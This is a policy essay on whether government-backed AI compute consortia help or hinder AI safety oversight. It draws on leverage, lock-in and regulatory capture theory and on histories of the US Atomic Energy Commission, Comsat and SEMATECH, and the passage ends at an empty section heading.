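# Whether state-backed compute consortia strengthen or weaken AI safety oversight

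## What a state-backed compute consortium is and what safety oversight requires

A state-backed compute consortium is a lasting arrangement in which a government and several firms jointly supply, fund or enable large-scale computing for artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is shorthand for the specialised chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments enter these arrangements hoping for economic growth, scientific results or military advantage. They would also have to act if one of the resulting models proved dangerous, so a government can end up overseeing a firm that is also its partner.

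Safety oversight is a public body's power to inspect AI development, test models, set requirements, stop releases and punish breaches. Some argue that public support for computing strengthens this power because a government can attach conditions to what it gives. Others argue that support weakens it because governments seldom punish projects that their own plans depend on.

### Why frontier AI draws governments in

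A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and developers have reached that level largely by using more compute. Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows around fivefold a year. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times each year since 2020. On that trend, a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

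AI data centers cost far more than the training runs done in them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. In November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was the one Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle. It had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computers, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego draws on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028. These are estimates, mostly from satellite images and permit documents, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The upward trend is still clear. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest site by computing capacity has doubled every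 seven months since August 2024.

Large technology firms need governments for grid connections, building permits and licences to ship controlled chips across borders. They can fund data centres themselves: Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital spending of $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI considers power the main factor in where the big sites go, and expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of US generating capacity, but it would be about 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

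Governments have their own reasons to take part. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has been installed in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that AI's development by private companies is unusual by historical standards, since states were deeply involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. The paper adds that the US government may want more control over AI as officials grasp the national security implications.

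### Forms of backing, and what counts as a consortium

State backing comes in at least seven forms: money (grants and tax breaks), land and permits, power, chip licences, government purchases, loan guarantees and shares. Published lists overlap but differ slightly. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* counts preferential tariffs and faster permitting as assistance alongside grants and loans, while Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* includes defence procurement, chip access and public datasets. A wide definition is more useful here because getting a permit two years early can be worth more to a firm than a cash grant.

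A state-backed compute consortium includes several firms and a government that is itself a party, under an arrangement that outlasts a single transaction such as a grant or permit. The Genesis Mission Consortium in the United States fits this description. Stargate does not, because it is a private venture with official endorsement. Quartz describes it as a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, with about seven gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of more than $400 billion. Endorsement gives officials very little they can later withdraw. Governments still have some leverage over Stargate's sites, which need permits and electricity, but that leverage comes from ordinary land and electricity law, and the joint venture does not add to it.

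### The five powers

*To see* is to know who is training what, where, and under what security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the duties governments might impose on frontier developers into four groups: notifying the government before a large training run, informing it about security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. The usual trigger is a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Governments use this crude proxy for a model's abilities because those abilities often become known only after training. All four duties give a government information, but they don't give it the power to halt anything.

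*To test* is to examine a model directly, and a test's value depends on the tester's access. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes weighting testers' hours by access, counting an hour with a model's full internals as 1.0 and an hour through an ordinary public interface as 0.2. The weights are placeholders, but they illustrate how little a regulator can test with only a customer's access. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

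To *require* is to impose binding duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. CAISI has no such authority. Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, has a mandate to compel reports of AI incidents or take enforcement action over them. To *stop* is to block a training run or a release, and to *punish* is to impose a penalty after a breach.

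The table lists the powers each form of backing could plausibly supply, based on what that form lets officials withhold. It does not show how often officials have actually withheld anything.

| Form of backing | Powers it could supply | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and tax breaks | See, through reporting duties; require; punish, up to the sum at stake | A rich firm can hand the money back |
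| Land and permits | See the site; require; stop construction | Little hold on a finished building, unless the state is the landlord |
| Power | See consumption; stop the machines | The firm can run a copy of the model elsewhere |
| Chip licences | See where chips go; require security; stop expansion | No hold on chips already in place |
| Purchases | Test before buying; require; punish by cancelling | Other customers can still buy |
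| Loan guarantees | See the accounts; require, through the loan terms | If the firm defaults, the treasury pays |
| Shares | See, through a shareholder's right to information; stop, with a veto or a majority | The state loses money when the firm does |

Most of these instruments apply to buildings, chips or balance sheets, while safety regulators worry about models. Epoch AI can find a gigawatt data centre from its cooling equipment in satellite images, but once the site is running it often does not know who is using the compute. A government that backs a site could require disclosure of who uses the compute as a condition of its support, but it would have to add that requirement deliberately.

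Tech Policy Press accepts that society should get something back for public support, but argues that safety rules should come from general laws enforced by independent regulators and courts, not from a shareholder's pressure. One concern is that a government with special powers over a firm might use them to direct its models' output. Terms attached to public support also apply only to firms that accept it, so a developer with its own power plant and no public money would escape them.

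### The leverage argument and the lock-in argument

Leverage is the influence a government has over a firm because it can credibly withhold something the firm needs. The argument from leverage is that frontier developers need inputs the state controls, so the state can attach conditions to supplying them. A condition is a duty that the firm accepts in return for support and that the state can enforce by withdrawing or reclaiming the support. Officials check whether the firm meets the condition, and the firm complies because it expects to lose the support otherwise. The approach is attractive because much of it can work without a new safety statute. That matters in a country like the United States, where a new administration revoked the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier development.

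Lock-in is dependence on particular firms so deep that replacing or penalising them becomes too disruptive. It begins with the same act of support, when the state backs a few firms. The state then moves some of its own research or defence work onto their machines and promises voters the results. Rival suppliers lose ground or never appear. A penalty would now interrupt the state's own work, so officials hesitate to impose one, and the firms notice and start treating the conditions on their support as optional. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) offers a useful test, under which a system has become infrastructure when others organise their work around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption. The paper is conceptual and does not measure any actual case of dependence.

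The two arguments can both be true of the same project at different times. A government has the most leverage before it signs, and dependence builds up afterwards.

Another complication is that a government may use its leverage over AI firms to get cheap computing for its laboratories without requiring anything on safety. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* recalls a precedent in American railways. The federal government subsidised the lines and in return got special low rates for its own freight and passengers. Farmers in towns with a single line had no such leverage, and a short haul from such a town could cost up to twice as much per unit of weight as a longer haul on a route with competing carriers. They got relief through regulation, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887.

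### An illustration: what a threat is worth

Suppose a firm accepts a safety condition whenever it costs less than *p* × *S*, where *S* is the value of the state support at risk and *p* is the firm's estimate of the chance that the state would withdraw that support after a breach. Take two hypothetical firms that each receive support worth $10 billion. If the first puts *p* at 0.5, it will accept a condition costing up to $5 billion. If the second puts *p* at 0.05, its limit is $500 million. The first would therefore accept a release delay costing $1 billion and the second would reject it, although both receive the same support.

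The probability *p* can fall this far without any bribery, because the state comes to need the project and would lose something by withdrawing. Let *D* be the cost to the state of withdrawing, and *G* the value it places on enforcing its condition. The state withdraws only if *G* is larger than *D*. The firm cannot observe *G*, so suppose it thinks any value between zero and $4 billion is equally likely. When *D* is $2 billion, half of that range lies above it and *p* is 0.5. Suppose the state then moves its scientists onto the firm's machines, guarantees the loans and buys some shares, until *D* reaches $3.8 billion. Only a twentieth of the range now lies above *D*, so *p* is 0.05.

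*S* is also smaller than it looks. Money that the state has already paid and cannot recover is no longer at risk, and support that a firm could replace from private investors is worth less to it than its face value. $10 billion is also only about 2.4% of the $413 billion that the four big firms spent in 2025. For firms of that size, scarce resources such as electricity, permits and chips probably matter more than cash. If officials would discover only half of all breaches, *p* is half what it would be if they discovered them all, so oversight first requires the power to see what firms are doing.

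A contract can raise *p* again. A clawback is a term that lets the government recover support when a firm breaks a condition. AI Now Institute wants clawbacks that are automatic, proportional to the breach and based on independent data, not the firm's own claims. Its conditions concern jobs, energy bills and pollution, but the same mechanism would work for model safety. With automatic terms, recovery doesn't depend on an official who would rather not order it, though a later government could still waive the terms.

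The number of firms also matters. If a consortium has five members and can continue with four, the state loses little by expelling one, so *D* stays low and the threat of expulsion remains believable. Most of that advantage disappears if all five depend on a single machine or a single chip supplier.

### Capture

Dependence makes officials unable to act. They may also be unwilling. Capture is the state of an overseer that has come to serve the interests of those it oversees, and the modern theory of it starts with the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler's thesis was that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". (The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe.)

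Oil import quotas cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, and Stigler estimated in his article that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. Refiners wanted quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, whereas a quota kept its value for those who already had one. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. By that logic, established AI firms should value permits, grid connections and chip licences more than grants, and should prefer safety conditions that a newcomer would struggle to meet. Motives are hard to judge because the same condition can improve safety and benefit incumbents.

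Later writers found Stigler's picture too simple. A rebuttal in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary denied that industry as a rule acquires regulation, and argued that regulators' beliefs about the consequences matter a great deal, as does the information they get. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for cases where interest groups flood an agency with complex material that it must consider but cannot properly check. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that bank regulators before 2008 came to believe sincerely that what the banks wanted was good for the public. ProMarket lists Kwak's three channels of influence: officials lean towards people they see as their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. A consortium in which public and company engineers work together for years would expose officials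 to all three.

One of Kwak's cases is very similar to the bargain at issue here. The US Securities and Exchange Commission let the large investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models, which allowed them to borrow more. In exchange, the commission got new powers to oversee them. It hardly used those powers, so the condition the banks had accepted barely constrained them.

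Capture is much easier to allege than to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and pundits see it everywhere on thin evidence. Their best example is a letter about the Interstate Commerce Commission. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the commission's abolition, since its supervision was almost entirely nominal and it would grow friendlier with age. Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter expected it. Carpenter and Moss's volume therefore defines capture strictly, requiring that the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Kwak distinguishes strong capture, which produces regulation that harms the public, from weak capture, which only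 reduces the good that regulation does. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that cultural capture is very hard to demonstrate, because any regulatory decision has too many possible causes.

AI seems prone to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes fast, the firms know more than the regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The evidence that capture has happened is more mixed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms include consortia setting standards without other stakeholders, officials holding stakes in the firms they regulate, and private interests being presented as public ones. However, the team chose articles about AI regulation, a quarter of them from its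 own members' collection, and before discussion the two readers of each article agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100. The study is a good guide to what to look for, but the team acknowledges that it does not measure how much capture there is.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one channel of information capture by extracting the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments to US agencies on AI. They found no sign that firms were flooding regulators with technical material. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, and universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. This counts against a crude version of the information-capture argument, but it has limited application to a consortium, where firms can talk to officials in working groups and contract negotiations that leave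 no public docket.

### Three questions for any arrangement

Control of a consortium depends on who writes the conditions, who checks that they are met and who can withdraw support. If the same office must both make the project succeed and police it, *p* is likely to be low from the start.

Friendly relations and a generous contract are grounds for suspecting regulatory capture, but they don't prove it. Showing capture requires a decision that favoured the firms over the public interest, as people could have understood it at the time, and some sign that the firms brought the decision about. If the evidence shows only that the state was too dependent on the firms to act, the problem is lock-in, and the state needs another supplier rather than another regulator.

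Accountability is the ability of legislatures, auditors, courts and the public to learn what was done in a consortium and impose consequences. It applies to officials as much as to firms. If a condition is broken and the government does not withdraw support, someone outside the government must be able to read the contract and ask why.

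## 1946–1989: atomic energy and satellites under a government that was also the promoter

For twenty years, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote and regulate the commercial nuclear industry. Congress set up the commission in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic technology, mostly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms in and gave the AEC three jobs: building weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these jobs were incompatible within a single agency. Their account is critical of the AEC even though they wrote it as historians for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work.

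The country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity in 1954, but officials were in a hurry because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian reactors. Utilities were warier, since nuclear plants would cost far more than coal plants and profits looked distant. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its laboratories, subsidise some of their own research and waive fuel charges for seven years, if they would pay for the plants. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which alone oversaw the AEC, thought this too slow and pressed it for more reactors. A bill that would have ordered the AEC itself to build six pilot plants narrowly failed in 1956.

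### The Detroit consortium

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium of utilities led by Detroit Edison, submitted the first application under the 1955 programme. It asked to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was much less familiar than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that it had too little information to say that the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

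The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was meanwhile trying to convince a sceptical House committee that industry was making progress. He told it in June that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he would attend the ceremony. The AEC had not yet decided on the permit. It granted one on August 2 by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional" because the company still had to settle the safety questions before it could operate. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit on such terms, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor. It offered the Joint Committee a copy only if the committee kept it confidential. (Some of the reactor's fuel did melt in October 1966, without a serious release of radiation.)

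The AEC had little leverage even before it signed the permit, because few companies had come forward and its chairman needed a success to show Congress.

### Price-Anderson and what the government asked in return

Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other American industry, but reactor builders wanted far more coverage. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1957 that without government insurance the company would stop work on a plant under construction, and the chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would not load fuel at Indian Point, near New York City.

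Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957. The government would pay up to $500 million in claims above the $60 million of private cover, and liability would be capped at $560 million. If damage exceeded the cap, victims would have to ask Congress for more. Senator Clinton Anderson, who led the Joint Committee, chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving industry an unlimited guarantee. WASH-740, a study for the AEC by Brookhaven National Laboratory, had just estimated the worst case at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The cap would have covered 8% of that property damage. Brookhaven's scientists thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but their guesses ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

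Companies had said they could not operate without the indemnity, which showed the government how much leverage it had. The 1957 bill required reactor owners to pay an annual fee, but its more important demands were on the AEC. Anderson, still angry about the Detroit permit, added three amendments that gave the outside safety panel a statutory basis, made its licensing reports public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because it wanted the indemnity.

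Congress asked more of the companies when it renewed the scheme. Under the 1957 law, victims might have had to prove negligence in state courts to receive compensation. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how the 1966 amendments made reactor owners waive the defence that they had not been negligent, along with other defences, after a serious accident. Insurers feared nuisance suits, so the AEC limited the waiver to accidents that released a substantial amount of radiation and also did substantial harm, such as killing or hospitalising five people within thirty days. The waiver was a real condition on public support, and the industry accepted it, but it concerned compensation and did nothing directly to make accidents less likely.

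### The accident study of 1964–65

The coal industry objected to Price-Anderson as a subsidy and asked why a safe technology needed it. At a 1964 hearing on the law, Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update WASH-740 before the indemnity came up for renewal. Commissioner James Ramey said it would. The account of what followed comes from Walker, who had full access to the commission's files.

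Brookhaven's scientists again assumed that a reactor's safety systems and containment building had failed. The 1957 study had modeled a plant of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts, and the new one modeled a 1,000-megawatt plant, so there was much more radioactive material to escape. One estimate put deaths as high as 45,000. The draft put damage at $17 billion, and contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania.

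AEC staff hoped that low odds would soften these numbers. Brookhaven declined to estimate any, so the commission turned to the Planning Research Corporation, which had data from 1,500 reactor-years of operation. Its experts were 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. That is about the best bound that 1,500 years without a catastrophe can support, because a fleet with a true risk of one in 500 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through them unharmed:

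(1 − 1/500)<sup>1500</sup> ≈ 0.05

The figure therefore mostly reflected how little data there was, but it was still useless for reassuring people. A second method, which relied heavily on expert judgment, gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, and the AEC's regulatory staff thought those useless too.

The commission now needed a frightening worst case to justify renewing Price-Anderson, but it did not want opponents of nuclear power to have the details. Clifford Beck, the regulatory official in charge of the update, showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade body. The committee's chairman proposed sending Congress a short statement instead. Commissioner John Palfrey at first argued for publication. The AEC was then considering reactors inside cities, and he pointed out that it would be telling residents to accept a risk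 that the manufacturers would not.

Palfrey lost the argument and went along with the decision. In June 1965, after AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg had shown Holifield a draft, the commission sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. In it, the AEC conceded that damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, but gave no figures. Ramey persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* to print nothing about the study. When David Pesonen, a campaigner against a reactor planned for California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that no new report existed or was contemplated. Congress extended Price-Anderson for ten years in 1965. The AEC released the drafts only in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

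The AEC's own wish to promote reactors is enough to explain its decision not to publish the safety study. Officials in its reactor development division had objected to publication before the industry's committee saw anything. The decision still looks like capture, because the industry saw a study that the public could not and got the outcome it wanted. Walker judges that the commission's commitment to promoting reactors compromised the regulatory programme, but notes that engineers lost no vital knowledge, because the update's methods were not much better than the old ones.

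The AEC also made an informal bargain with the coal lobby in the spring of 1965. AEC officials would stop criticising coal plants for air pollution, and the coal companies would stop attacking reactors on safety. The coal industry had been one of the few critics with the money and the motive to ask about the study.

### The emergency cooling hearings of 1972–73

A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, at first about 7% of its operating level, and can melt if the cooling water escapes. Designers had long relied on the containment building to hold in any radioactive material that was released. In 1967 a task force of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) conceded that in the new, larger plants a melted core might break through the building. Safety then depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water. Nobody had tested such a system at realistic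 scale. The AEC was building a reactor to do so, but the project fell years behind, partly because the commission moved money to its breeder reactor programme.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's Idaho test site tested emergency cooling on a small mock-up of a reactor, with a core 9 inches long instead of 144. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had drained the vessel. The mock-up differed from a real reactor in many ways, but nobody had predicted the result. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and, for a while, from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a new campaign group, attacked the rules as vague, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's doubts.

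By then opponents could raise the issue in every licensing hearing. A court opinion published by Justia describes one case with 31 safety objections. The licensing board rejected 17, scheduled one for a hearing, and set 10 aside as challenges to the commission's own rules or cooling criteria. The objectors dropped the other three. The AEC hoped that a single national hearing would settle the matter for all plants.

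The hearing began in January 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The commission's own experts disagreed in public about its rules, and according to Wellock, opponents accused the commission of stifling a staff witness who dissented. The outside safety panel did not take part. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, its chairman, Siess (1972), told the AEC that the panel should advise only through written reports stating its agreed view, and that neither members nor staff should participate personally. The rule was defensible for an advisory committee, but it kept some of the best-informed people away from cross-examination.

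The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one. The hearing damaged the AEC far more than the accident study had, and it was also a better test of the commission, because critics could question the evidence in public and the rule changed afterwards.

### Why Congress split the agency

The AEC tried to reform itself first. In 1971 a federal appeals court rebuked it for reading a new environmental law too narrowly, and the commission decided not to appeal. That October its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry executives not to expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles. Many critics welcomed the speech but still distrusted an agency that regulated the same industry it promoted.

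The Joint Committee's staff had considered separating regulation from promotion after the Detroit affair but advised against it, mainly because a body that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. By 1974 the industry was much larger, and the Arab oil embargo had led President Nixon to want a new agency that would license nuclear plants faster. Congress divided the AEC that year with support from both people who wanted stricter regulation and people who wanted quicker permits. The NRC took over civilian safety in January 1975, and promotion and weapons went to the Energy Research and Development Administration.

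The split fixed the most obvious defect, since officials responsible for developing reactors could no longer overrule the safety staff. But it did not give the regulator new knowledge. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

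One warning had come from a study that the AEC commissioned in 1972, hoping it would end concern over WASH-740. Commission officials expected Norman Rasmussen, the engineering professor who led it, to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. His draft of August 1974 put the probability at one in 17,000, nearly sixty times higher, and found that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. But the summary compared these very uncertain odds with well-measured ones, such as those for plane crashes, and critics attacked it harshly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself attributes the study's problems to the AEC's role as promoter. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. The AEC had funded useful safety research but made it easier to dismiss by trying to use it as publicity.

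### The weapons plants

Congress did not give the NRC authority over the nuclear weapons plants. In 1977 the plants passed to the new Energy Department, which now also leads the federal AI consortium. Companies had run these sites for the government since the 1940s. DuPont, for example, operated Savannah River in South Carolina, and Union Carbide operated Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In 1969 the AEC had about 7,200 employees, and its contractors had about 125,000.

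The Energy Department set production targets, paid the contractors, wrote most of the safety rules and checked whether the contractors followed them. The contractors did not need a licence from an outside regulator. The department also argued that federal hazardous-waste law did not cover its nuclear operations, until a court in Tennessee ruled against it in 1984. Because of secrecy, neighbours and state officials often could not learn what a plant was releasing. Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, call the department's nuclear sites the worst hazardous-waste problem in the country. Civilian reactors also had many problems after 1974, but their regulator did not need their output.

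In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, five experts whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The board can inspect the sites, demand documents and issue public recommendations, which the energy secretary must accept or reject in writing. It cannot license a plant or fine a contractor. Of the five powers of oversight, it is strong only in the power to see, and it relies on publicity for the other four.

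The board had barely been set up when other agencies made the most dramatic intervention. On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) arrived with a search warrant at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver where Rockwell International made plutonium cores for bombs. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals. One part of the federal government had needed a criminal investigation to find out what was happening at a site another part owned. The FBI and the EPA had their own legal powers and were not responsible for producing weapons.

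### Comsat

In the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, Congress created Comsat, a private company with some public directors, to run the American share of an international satellite network. The government supplied launches and gave Comsat a privileged legal position but bought no stock. When Comsat sold its shares in 1964, half went to telecommunications carriers and half to the public. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, bought about 29% of all the shares.

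Comsat had fifteen directors. The carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could fill as many seats as the president. AT&T was also Comsat's largest customer and a part-owner of the undersea cables that competed with satellites. Three directors out of fifteen can learn a good deal about a company but cannot block its decisions. The Federal Communications Commission had formal regulatory control over Comsat's rates. Although none of this concerned safety, it suggests that a few government seats on a board are a weak substitute for a regulator.

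### Do regulators go easier on public bodies?

Nuclear power was unusual, so the AEC's failings might not generalize to other industries. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) looked for a wider pattern in American environmental law. They predicted that public bodies would break rules more often than firms do, because they need political approval to raise money for compliance and rarely face competitors. They also predicted that regulators would punish public bodies less. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the public that the regulator is meant to protect, and the EPA could not realistically shut down the Navy. Public bodies also have allies in legislatures. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that violated environmental law and then got an exemption from Congress.

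The enforcement half of the theory resembles the earlier condition that a state withdraws support only when it values enforcement more than what it loses by withdrawing. Konisky and Teodoro tested both halves on facilities that do the same work under different owners. Their Clean Air Act records covered more than 3,000 power plants and more than 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and their Safe Drinking Water Act records covered more than 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations, study finds* (2015) gives the average differences in compliance.

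| Law | Measure | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Out of compliance | 9% more likely |
| Clean Air Act | High-priority violation | 20% more likely |
| Clean Air Act | Fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Clean Air Act | Punitive sanction after a violation | 1% less likely |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Health violations | 14% more |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
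| Safe Drinking Water Act | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

The gap in violations is fairly consistent. The evidence on leniency is less so, because regulators fined public violators considerably less often but the other two enforcement gaps are tiny. Ownership may not explain all of these differences, since public facilities can be providers of last resort in difficult places. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in an earlier study of water systems that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's results mostly agree with their own.

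Unlike a town waterworks, a compute consortium has member firms with rivals and shareholders, and they don't need a council vote to pay for safety work. The first half of the theory therefore applies poorly to consortia. The second half applies better, because a regulator may hesitate to punish any supplier that its own government relies on, whoever owns it. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows about every violation, which is doubtful even for chimney emissions and much less plausible for a new technology.

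Konisky and Teodoro revive a 1977 argument by the political scientists Wilson and Rachal that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may not be compatible. On that view, people who want strict regulation should often prefer to leave day-to-day management to the private sector.

### What state control added

The AEC also did a good deal of serious regulation. It reviewed each reactor before construction and again before operation. Its staff required backup safety equipment and assumed bad conditions when judging designs, often over the industry's protests. In 1971 the commission proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100, although most plants were already far below the old limits.

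The Atomic Energy Commission's regulators could also obstruct a project that the commission badly wanted. In the early 1960s the AEC had few applications for new reactors, and it cited a plant planned for Bodega Bay, California, as proof of progress. The site was close to the San Andreas fault. Geologists from the Interior Department, which had no stake in the reactor, warned that an earthquake could move the ground beneath it by up to three feet. In 1964 the AEC's regulatory staff concluded that unproven design measures should not be relied on to handle that movement, and the utility abandoned the site later that year. Local protest also played a part, but the staff's conclusion is hard to reconcile with a simple account of regulatory capture.

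Much of the AEC's technical knowledge came from its work as a promoter. It owned test reactors and funded the national laboratories that produced both the alarming accident estimates and the failed cooling test. A regulator with no research programme might have had to rely on the manufacturers' claims. Expertise was still scarce, however, and between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew roughly sevenfold. After Three Mile Island, the NRC expanded its resident inspector programme and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site, where they could observe daily operations.

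Most of these powers came from the licensing law and did not depend on whether a company took public money. Of the five companies or groups that had announced nuclear plants by August 1955, two chose to build without government assistance, but they needed the same licence as the other three.

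## 1987–2002: the chip consortium SEMATECH and the US car partnership

In 1987, fourteen American companies formed SEMATECH, a non-profit research consortium, to catch up with Japanese firms in chipmaking. The Defense Department paid about half of its costs. In 1993, the federal government joined the three big American carmakers in a programme to build a family car that would use a third as much fuel. Neither consortium was responsible for overseeing safety, but both show how much control a government got over research it helped to pay for. Critics also accused the car programme of taking the place of regulation.

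### How SEMATECH worked

Japan overtook the United States as the leading chip producer in 1985. A Defense Department advisory panel then compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and judged that Japanese companies led in 12 and American companies in 5. The panel warned that American weapons would suffer, which gave the department a reason to pay for commercial research. Officials also told Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, that no other agency could have afforded it (*The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities*, 1989).

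Congress gave SEMATECH about $100 million a year from 1988. The consortium's members, which included IBM, Intel, AT&T and Texas Instruments, had to contribute at least as much. They also lent most of the technical staff. By September 1989, 181 of their employees were working at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas. These assignments usually lasted two years, and SEMATECH promised not to hire the employees permanently without their employer's agreement. The government's main presence was one programme manager from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with two helpers from other offices.

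That manager sat on SEMATECH's board without a vote. Congress wanted industry to lead, so it limited the Defense Department's ability to change the research programme. The United States Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015), the chapter of federal law that covers SEMATECH, also exempted the department's agreement with SEMATECH from the usual rules on government contracts. The department could use SEMATECH's technology and pass it to defence contractors, but could not give it to anyone for commercial use. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, advice from the think tank CSIS for a later federal chip research centre, counts this simple, industry-led structure among the reasons SEMATECH survived.

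DARPA had the most influence over SEMATECH before it signed anything. It thought the consortium's first operating plan was too vague, and it disliked the proposal to spend more than 80% of the budget in-house. Before releasing any money in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to promise a detailed plan and to spend at least 20% on outside research. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) describes a much bigger change that the member companies initiated the following year. After an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, SEMATECH cut back its work on manufacturing methods and put more money into those suppliers. By 1991 it was spending about 48% of its budget on outside research.

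### Who checked the money

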